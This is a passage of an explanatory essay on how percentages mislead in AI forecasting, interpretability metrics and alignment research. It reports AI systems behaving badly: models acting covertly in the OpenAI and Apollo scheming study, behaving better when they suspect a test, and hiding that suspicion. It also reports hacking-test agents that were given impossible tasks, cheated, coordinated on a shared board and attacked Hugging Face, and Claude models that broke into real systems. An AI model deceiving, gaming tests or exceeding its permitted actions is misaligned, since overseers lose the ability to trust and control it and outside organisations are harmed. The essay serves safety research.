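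All three measures gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people had chosen the numbers for all three, and they admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

The full model also needed a rule for how AI would become able to do the last coding tasks. The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped logistic curve as models become more capable. An ordinary logistic curve gets ever closer to 100 percent without reaching it, so people would always be better at some important tasks. The forecasters thought this unrealistic, so they made the curve level off above 100 percent so that it crosses 100 percent at a definite point.

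Suppose the curve levels off at 102 percent. Going from 50 to 90 percent then takes about 2 units of capability, and going from 90 to 100 percent takes another 1.9. On an ordinary curve, which levels off at 100 percent, going from 50 to 90 percent takes 2.2 units, going from 90 to 99 percent takes 2.4, and going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes 2.3, but the curve never reaches 100 percent. The two curves are never more than two percentage points apart, so data on the first 90 percent could hardly show which is right. The forecasters have to use their judgment to decide whether the curve ever reaches 100 percent.

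### The November 2026 update

METR's estimate required another revision. If progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone had raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times its old level. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reached the same figure. Less than three months earlier, that figure had a chance of less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest.

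All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a lab would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human researchers.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
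| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | even odds before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's dates moved later by about two years, then earlier by a year and a half, and then earlier again by about three years, for a milestone that is probably harder. In August he still thought his forecast of 2030 had been better than the old model's forecast of December 2028. By November he expected both dates to prove too late.

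The group's comparison of events with its *AI 2027* scenario changed just as sharply. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. By August they put that pace at 70 to 90 percent, but the speed-up of AI research lagged well behind the other measures. In November the research speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Benchmark scores and data centres had been much easier to measure, but they were a poor guide to the research speed-up, which mattered most for the forecast.

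The new dates also depend on the method. A straight-line extension of the recent pace gives the summer or early autumn of 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity give mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their full model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November, the median was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the runs to match 1.2 in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months is slower than in a typical run that reaches 1.7 in November.

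All these methods use recent acceleration to predict the rest of the work, and the update relied on METR's report more than on any other evidence. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Suppose AI still accounts for 80 percent of the increase. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, AI has raised it to about 1.2 times its old level, no more than the group's figure for May. If the true pace is 3 times the old one, AI has raised it to 2.6 times.

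## Interpretability: how much of a model is explained

A language model learns its methods from data, and interpretability researchers try to work out how it produces its answers. Many measure progress by the percentage of the model's internal activity that their tools can reproduce, which is often very high. One tool explained 99.96 percent of the variance in a model's activity but missed a third of the variance outside a single dominant pattern.

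As with missing heritability, explaining variance is much easier than finding the individual causes. The two usual measures, explained variance and "loss recovered", can both approach 100 percent while most of a model's rarer concepts remain unidentified, including some that could matter for safety. A newer figure, that about 90 percent of a model's neurons have one main function, also depends on what researchers count.

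### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, called its activations, and every layer adds to those numbers. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model used in many of these studies, has 26 layers and uses 2,304 numbers per token.

A single number in the list rarely has an obvious meaning. Many researchers suspect that models store more concepts than they have numbers, which they call superposition. Each concept would then have its own direction, a particular pattern across all the numbers, and researchers call such a direction a feature. If they are right, a token's activations x are a sum of features:

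x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ.

Each f is a feature's direction, and each a is how strongly that feature is active. Almost all the strengths are zero for any one token. For example, a word in a contract might activate features for legal language and plural nouns, and few others.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find these directions. Its first half, the encoder, turns x into a short list of active features. Its second half, the decoder, adds up the directions of those features to produce a copy of x, written x̂. Training adjusts both halves to make

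|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

as small as possible. The first term penalises a bad copy, and the second penalises using many features at once. A popular design called TopK drops the second term and simply keeps the k strongest features, for example 64. The set of learned directions is the SAE's dictionary, which can have tens of thousands of entries or more. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature and try to label it. Early SAEs found features for DNA sequences and for legal terminology.

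### Why explained variance flatters

The commonest score compares the SAE's errors with the total variation in the activations:

explained variance = 1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²),

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 100 percent, and an SAE that always outputs the average scores zero. The rest is the fraction of variance unexplained.

A feature that is active on a share p of tokens, always with strength a and independently of the others, contributes p(1 − p)a² to the variance. A feature active on one token in 20 therefore contributes 4,750 times as much as an equally strong one active on one in 100,000. Strength matters even more, because a feature ten times as strong contributes a hundred times as much. An SAE can therefore get a high score by copying the common, strong features well and ignoring the others.

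Even a crude method can score well on explained variance. The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim sorted a small model's activations into 4,096 or 16,384 clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. This explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs did, though better SAEs often passed 90 percent. He didn't think the result was strong evidence against SAEs, but a score of 80 percent doesn't prove that activations are made of features. He also found that people calculate explained variance in at least two ways, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

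### Why loss recovered flatters

The other common score measures whether the model still works when researchers replace its activations at one layer with the SAE's copy. Language models predict the next token, and their loss is the average of −ln(the probability they gave to the token that came next). Lower is better. The score is

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model),

where L_zero is the loss after setting all the activations at that layer to zero. That wrecks the model so badly that it predicts about as well as random guessing. If the model's normal loss is 2, its loss with the SAE is 3 and its loss with zeros is 13, the SAE has recovered 91 percent. Almost anything looks good beside a wrecked model.

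Lucius Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed a more demanding comparison, based on the compute needed to train an ordinary model that predicts as badly as the one with the SAE inserted. For the best SAEs of the time, he put this at usually less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the original model's training compute. That was with an SAE at only one layer, and tracing a whole computation requires SAEs at several.

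He argues that the same increase in loss is much worse for a good model than for a bad one. Going from 4.5 to 5.0 undoes a little early training, but going from 1.5 to 2.0 can undo most of a model's training. As an invented example, suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.7, each doubling of training compute removes a tenth of the loss above that, and the original model has a loss of 2.

| Loss with the SAE inserted | Loss recovered | Compute to train an equally good model, as a share of the original |
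|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | 99.8% | 65% |
| 2.1 | 99.1% | 15% |
| 2.5 | 95.5% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 0.006% |

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed with Bushnaq but pointed out that the right curve for converting loss into compute is hard to find. He also guessed that SAEs could be useful despite the damage. Bushnaq's estimates are from 2024 and may be too harsh for newer SAEs, but the objection to the baseline still holds. His comparison can also understate how much an SAE misses, because it measures damage to predictions on ordinary text. An SAE that misses half of a model's features might raise the loss only slightly if those features are rare.

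### 3,200 planted features

In a real model, nobody knows the true features, so nobody can count how many an SAE has missed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four leading SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

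In the more realistic of two versions, the most common features were active in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

The planted frequencies account for much of this. Adding up each feature's contribution to the variance, from the commonest down, gives:

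| Commonest features | Share of the variance they supply |
|---|---|
| 8% | about 54% |
| 20% | about 86% |
| 43% | about 98.5% |
| 50% | about 99.3% |

An SAE could therefore miss the entire rarer half of the features and still explain more than 99 percent of the variance.

Rarity wasn't the only problem. In the other version, every feature was equally common, yet three designs recovered almost none of them while explaining about 67 percent of the variance. One recovered 3 features out of 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9 percent, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on the number of active features made it harder to copy the activations nearly as well using other combinations of directions.

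Real features are unlikely to be random and independent, so the team also tested SAEs on two real models. They compared normal SAEs with three versions that left an important part largely to chance. In the first, the dictionary consisted of fixed random directions. In the second, random encoder weights largely determined which texts activated each feature. In the third, each direction could move only a limited distance from its random starting point. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on how easily another AI could describe their features, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on detecting known concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing one fact without disturbing others.

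If a test barely distinguishes a trained dictionary from a partly random one, a high score on it is weak evidence that anyone has found the model's real features. The result doesn't prove that trained SAEs learn nothing, because a direction in the third version could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning.

### One direction that hides the rest

In some models, early layers produce a few enormous activations at certain tokens. These activations help control attention and can be nearly the same whatever the text is about. They are so large that most of the variance lies along one direction, so an SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it explains nothing else.

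Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out how much this hides. Let w be the share of variance along the dominant direction. The unexplained fraction u is then a weighted average of u₁, the fraction unexplained along that direction, and u₂, the fraction unexplained everywhere else:

u = w × u₁ + (1 − w) × u₂.

SAEs copy the dominant direction almost perfectly, so u₁ is close to zero and the first term drops out. That leaves

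u₂ ≈ u × 1/(1 − w).

In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 99.89 percent, so 1/(1 − w) is about 890. The SAE left 0.037 percent of the total variance unexplained, and multiplying that by 890 gives 33 percent. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2 percent for every model measured.

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Factor 1/(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 3.3 |
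| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 4.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 15 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 33 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | about 890 |

The same reported score of 99 percent would therefore mean that an SAE had missed about 3 percent of the other variance in Gemma-2-9B but a third of it in GPT-2.

The dominant direction also makes it harder to identify a model's most important features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one, then trained the SAE again from a different random start. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in the worst-affected models had no match in the second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. An SAE can build the dominant direction from many combinations of features, and each run produces a different combination.

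Their remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73 and 99.5 percent of the top 50 features then recurred from run to run. For Qwen, the unexplained share of the variance outside that direction fell by about a third, from 33 to roughly 22 percent. In the other models they tested, it fell by less than 5 percent of its former size, so most of the variance still unexplained was not a product of the measurement.

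*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes a similar problem with tokens whose activations are unusually large overall. It compares two SAE designs that explained the same share of variance but differed by 14.6 percent in how well a few of their features could detect known concepts. More than 55,000 features in the standard design responded to the size of the activations rather than to any particular content.

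### What larger dictionaries leave out

If an SAE misses features because its dictionary is too small, a larger one should find them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEs of many sizes and about 247,000 activations from each model. A small SAE's error on each token, multiplied by a single constant, predicted a larger SAE's error on the same token well. Larger SAEs made smaller errors, but their largest errors were mostly on the same tokens as the small SAE's.

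The errors were also strangely orderly. A simple linear formula, applied to the original activations, could predict about half of the error itself and more than 90 percent of the variation in its size. Engels and colleagues used this to split the error into three parts:

- Absent features are ones the SAE hasn't learned yet. This part shrinks as the dictionary grows.
- The remaining linear error is predictable from the activations, but the trend suggests that some of it would survive even in a very large dictionary.
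- Nonlinear error is what the linear formula can't predict. In the middle layers it stayed roughly constant across a wide range of dictionary sizes, as long as the number of active features per token didn't change.

If these trends continue, the error will level off well above zero, and extending the early improvement in a straight line will overestimate later progress. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the nonlinear error alone. These reconstructed their input less accurately and had features that were harder to interpret, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features. It still damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise. Engels and colleagues reduced it somewhat by using SAE outputs from earlier layers, so part of the remainder may require a different method rather than a bigger dictionary.

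Newer work gives more reason for optimism about larger SAEs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg (2026) argue that as SAEs grow, they learn features roughly in order from most to least common. They tested dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn text into numbers for tasks such as search. As the theory predicts, many features in the small dictionaries also appeared in all the larger ones. This conflicts with the usual view that features are unstable and split as dictionaries grow.

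But even on this theory, if the frequencies followed the same 1/k pattern as the million kinds of case, reaching features ten times rarer would require a dictionary ten times as large. It would also require enough text for those features to appear.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. After 5 million tokens, 1 percent of the full amount, the SAEs already reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference did. But for one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of the features closely matched the reference at that point, rising to 29 percent at 50 million tokens. A forecaster who watched only reconstruction quality would have thought training was almost finished when few of the SAE's features had settled.

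### Why a tiny remainder could matter for safety

Suppose a model has a feature that is active only when the model is about to deceive someone, which happens on one token in a million. If an average token has 64 active features of similar strength, the deception feature accounts for about one part in 64 million of the variance. An SAE that missed it would have the same explained variance to seven decimal places. A million features this rare would together account for less than 2 percent of the variance.

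Nobody knows whether a real model would represent deception in this way. It might instead combine several common features in an unusual way, and a researcher could overlook their combined effect even if an SAE contained all of them. Either way, a high percentage explained does not guarantee that the explained portion includes the dangerous part.

Researchers can improve their chances by collecting text in which the behaviour occurs. A feature active on one token in a million in ordinary text could be active on one in ten in a collection of lies, which would make it easy for an SAE to learn. But this works only for problems that somebody has thought of. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people wanted interpretability largely to explain and anticipate behaviour that nobody expected. Its performance on typical prompts is therefore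 a poor guide to its performance on the prompts that matter.

### Training methods that find rarer features

Part of the remainder comes from how people train SAEs. In ordinary training, a feature's learned direction improves only on tokens where the feature is active. If the feature is active on a fraction p of tokens and its learned direction is a distance d from the correct one, the average correction per step is proportional to p × d. A feature a thousand times rarer therefore takes about a thousand times as long to learn.

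*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called BeFOND that in effect divides each correction by the feature's expected frequency. This cancels the effect of frequency, so rare and common features move towards their correct directions at the same rate. BeFOND also replaces the encoder's single estimate with several rounds in which overlapping features compete to explain the same activation. On artificial data, it found rare features with few misses or false alarms.

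On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND detected known concepts as well as Google's published SAEs after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Google's. It kept improving as Vafaii and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from about 16,000 to 524,000 features, while the other designs mostly levelled off. So at least some of the apparent ceiling came from the older methods. BeFOND still needs examples, though, and a feature that is active on one token in 10 million is more likely than not to be absent from 6 million tokens.

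TopK SAEs have a further problem because they keep only a fixed number of features for each token. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) traces their unreliability in GPT-2 mainly to rare features competing for the last few places. Making the ranking of features more stable allowed the SAEs to detect more of the rare ones without making the reconstructions less accurate.

### Uses for a partial explanation

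An incomplete explanation can still reveal a problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a tool that uses two copies of a language model. One copy describes an activation in plain English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards them for accurate reconstructions. Anthropic used the tool when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had apparently concluded that it was being tested but didn't mention it. The team confirmed these findings with other methods.

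A discovery like this is valuable whether the tool explains 50 percent of the model or 99. Finding nothing is much less informative, because the problem could be in the part the tool can't describe. Partial interpretability is therefore better at showing that a model has a particular fault than at showing that it has none.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its goals accordingly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey explained that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how models work, but now concentrates on research that should help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning and finding the causes of incidents. One reason for the urgency is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its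 reasoning. The narrower goal is easier to reach, much as driverless taxis were easier without freeways, but the team could reach it while much of the model remained unexplained.

### The return to single neurons

Before SAEs, researchers tried to understand models through their neurons. A neuron in a language model calculates one number from a token's activations, multiplies a fixed direction by that number, and adds the result to the activations. Many researchers gave up on neurons because a single one often seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 an OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons.

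That view changed during 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that neurons can describe a model's computations about as compactly as SAE features can. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata) argued that the field had misread its early evidence and could study networks directly. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles". In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood.

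The models, the tools and the definition of an understood neuron all changed during the three years in which the figure rose from 1.7 to about 90 percent, so the rise doesn't show steady progress on one problem. Cammarata's work on image models shows how much the share of interpretable neurons can depend on the network. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an old model called InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with ordinary improvements to its design, 99 to 100 percent were.

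Cammarata warns that the 90 percent figure depends on where he sets the threshold for weak activations and on what he counts as one job. The neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He treats these responses as offshoots of one job, but someone stricter could count them as separate jobs. When he looked only at strong activations in smaller samples, about 97 percent of neurons had no arbitrary mixture of jobs.

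It therefore matters how much the weak activations contribute to a model's performance. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in another Qwen model to zero and found that the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. But Bushnaq's objection applies here. With the invented numbers used earlier, a 2.9 percent rise would take the loss from 2 to 2.058, about the loss of a model trained with less than a third of the compute.

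inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models with the same limit of 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest. Over the same range the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models look simpler by percentage and more complicated by count, and someone who has to trace what the neurons do will care more about the count.

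In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output on particular occasions. They found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata's figure counts poles instead of occasions, so the two figures support each other only loosely. A neuron could contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions without ever contributing both at once. For example, one neuron they examined adds "John" for the author of the fourth Gospel in one prompt and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper in another.

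Neurons are already useful in the same limited way as other partial explanations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared only to hide it.

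Having one main job is also a lower standard than being understood. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and another model used it to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Suppose the model misses 5 percent of the passages that activate the neuron and wrongly picks 5 percent of those that don't, and the neuron is active in one passage in 1,000. Then only about 2 percent of the passages it picks would activate the neuron. A description can therefore pass the test and still be much too broad. The descriptions were also most accurate for strong activations, so the weak ones are again the least understood.

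Most behaviour involves many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 poles, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of having one main job. The chance that all 20 do is only 12 percent. If each pole only has to be understood by somebody, and has a 97 percent chance of that, the chance that all 20 are understood is 54 percent.

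## Alignment: rare harmful behaviour and estimates of how much is solved

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, without deceiving them or causing harm. People describe its progress by how often a model misbehaves in tests, or by the share of the whole problem that researchers have solved. In 2025 OpenAI cut one rate of misbehaviour from 13 to 0.4 percent, although part of the fall may have come from the model detecting that it was being tested. A 2026 essay put the share of the problem solved at 10 to 20 percent.

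The rate of harmful behaviour is measured, but the estimate of how much of alignment is solved is mostly a guess. In both cases, the harmful or unsolved remainder could be small and still contain the failures that matter most.

### Rare failures at a billion queries a day

A model that misbehaves once in ten million queries will pass almost any test, but if it receives a billion queries a day, it will misbehave about 100 times daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

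By the rule of three, 1,000 queries without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. At a billion queries a day, a rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 3 million failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million would take about 30 million queries without a failure.

The average rate also doesn't show how the risk is spread across queries. Every query might have a one-in-ten-million chance of producing the bad behaviour, or one query in ten million might produce it every time. At a billion queries a day, both give an average of 100 failures. But in the second case, anyone who finds a bad query can trigger the behaviour at will, and a developer who finds the query first can fix the problem.

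### Forecasting from the worst test queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast failures that a test is too small to show. It relies on the fact that a query can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if the model nearly always refuses.

1. Collect test queries of the kind that people will send after release, such as requests for instructions to make a dangerous chemical.
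2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. Researchers can sample many answers and count, or calculate the model's probability of giving one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, since fewer queries have higher scores.
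5. Extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n. This gives the score, and so the elicitation probability, to expect from the worst of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assumed the pattern called Gumbel, in which the line in step 4 is nearly straight for high scores. The worst query's probability then follows

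−ln p = C × n^(−c),

where C and c come from the fitted line.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-100-million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has halved, and according to the formula it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
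|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 |

An ordinary test, with one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, would almost certainly have found no failures. But if the model answered 100,000 such queries once each, the chance of at least one failure would be a little over 40 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

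For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these as the test set and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also forecast with a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries rather than just the top ten.

| What they forecast | Average error, top-ten method | Average error, log-normal curve |
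|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 means a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50. This is a large error, but many of the true probabilities were tiny. When the team used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

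The log-normal curve did worse because typical queries are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones. Underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates, and the curve underestimated the worst query 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the top-ten method.

The method also worked on a different kind of behaviour. The team gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a health or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when the model had never favoured such an option during the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in real work.

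The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same mix as later ones and that users don't adapt, but real attackers change their approach when a model refuses. With only ten points to fit, one unusual query can shift the whole line. The largest extrapolation in the study was by a factor of about 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to the billion queries of a single day is a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

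Step 2 can take a lot of computation, because measuring a one-in-a-million chance by plain sampling takes millions of answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reduce this by repeatedly shifting computation towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in the rare behaviour, as described in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another approach, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common stages. If each of six stages follows the previous one a tenth of the time, the whole chain has a one-in-a-million chance, but a few hundred samples per stage are enough for a rough estimate.

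*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports another successful forecast, which used 30 percent of 7,725 queries to predict the worst risks in the other 70 percent. This was a much easier test than forecasting a public release, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and all the queries were paraphrases of the same 309 originals, 25 for each.

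### Training that cut covert actions thirtyfold

Developers also try to reduce these rates. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The two organisations studied scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims. As a stand-in for scheming, they measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task.

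OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles against deception and to reason about them before acting. Across more than 180 test situations that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, a gain of one and a half nines, and o4-mini's fell from 8.7 to 0.3 percent.

The improvement was much smaller on conversations resembling real use of ChatGPT, where a model might claim to have fixed some code when it hadn't. Deception fell from 31.4 to 14.2 percent, an improvement of about a third of a nine. OpenAI warns that the results aren't directly comparable because the two tests use different methods, and says it doesn't fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

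One possible reason is that models can notice they are being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers edited a model's written reasoning to add the idea that it was in a test, and more common when they removed that idea. The training had also made the models more likely to notice tests.

Suppose a hypothetical model acts covertly 10 percent of the time when it thinks the situation is real and 0.1 percent of the time when it suspects a test. If it recognises 10 percent of tests, its measured rate of covert action is about 9 percent. If the only effect of training is that it now recognises 97 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to about 0.4 percent, even though its behaviour in real situations hasn't changed.

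OpenAI's result probably reflects some real improvement, since deception also fell by more than half on the realistic conversations. But the true improvement could be anywhere from about twofold to thirtyfold, so forecasts based on it could differ widely. The 0.4 percent also isn't a rate for everyday use, because the researchers designed the situations to elicit misbehaviour.

### Failures that many copies share

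Copies of an AI model, like Waymo's cars, can all make the same mistake at once, and an average failure rate doesn't show this. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 100 copies fail every day, and the number rarely goes above 130. If the failures all have the same cause, all 10,000 copies fail together on about one day in 100, and none fail on the other days.

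The average is the same, but the second company is in much more danger. It also has less warning, because someone who watched the agents for three months would have a 40 percent chance of seeing no failures. The rule of three doesn't help here, since 10,000 copies doing the same thing are closer to one test than to 10,000.

Two incidents in 2026 suggest that agents' failures can be far from independent. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills, intending each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board that one agent had set up, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models.

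METR's investigation found two shared causes. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, so they had the same reason to look for a way to cheat. Once one agent had created the board, others found it and built on each other's work. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, explains that she had expected the activity to come from one initial agent or from a test designed for groups.

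Testing one agent at a time could not have measured this. If each of 30,000 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of making such a discovery, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will. After that, the chance that any other agent misbehaves depends mostly on whether it hears about the discovery.

Anthropic found the second case when it checked its own records after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

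Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is a poor measure of the risk. Four of the six runs came from a single scenario, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In all four, the same model eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop for that reason. The overall rate is low mainly because the model was rarely in that situation.

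The other two incidents involved different models. One briefly realised that it might be on the real internet but then rejected the idea. The newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real. That may be a sign of improvement, but Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its later alignment assessment identified two recurring faults in the models themselves. The models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Correcting the configuration removes this particular opportunity for harm without fixing either fault.

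### Counting alignment in person-years

These rates don't measure how much of the whole alignment problem remains. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, tries to estimate this by comparing the work done on alignment so far with the work that older problems required. It starts from a scale of difficulty drawn by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The scale runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (an unsolved problem in computer science), to impossible.

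The author used AI chatbots to estimate the effort behind each example in person-years:

- Making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, between about 1700 and 1900.
- Apollo took 3.3 to 3.7 million, including the earlier rocketry it built on.
- AI safety and alignment have taken 3,600 to 27,000 so far, with a middle estimate of about 10,000.

The range for alignment is wide partly because some of the chatbots' estimates didn't overlap, and the author kept the lowest and highest figures. Dividing the work so far by each of the two historical totals shows how much the percentage depends on which total is used.

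| Alignment work so far | As a share of steam engine safety | As a share of Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 person-years | 12–24% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 person-years | 33–67% | 0.3% |
| 27,000 person-years | 90–180% | 0.7–0.8% |

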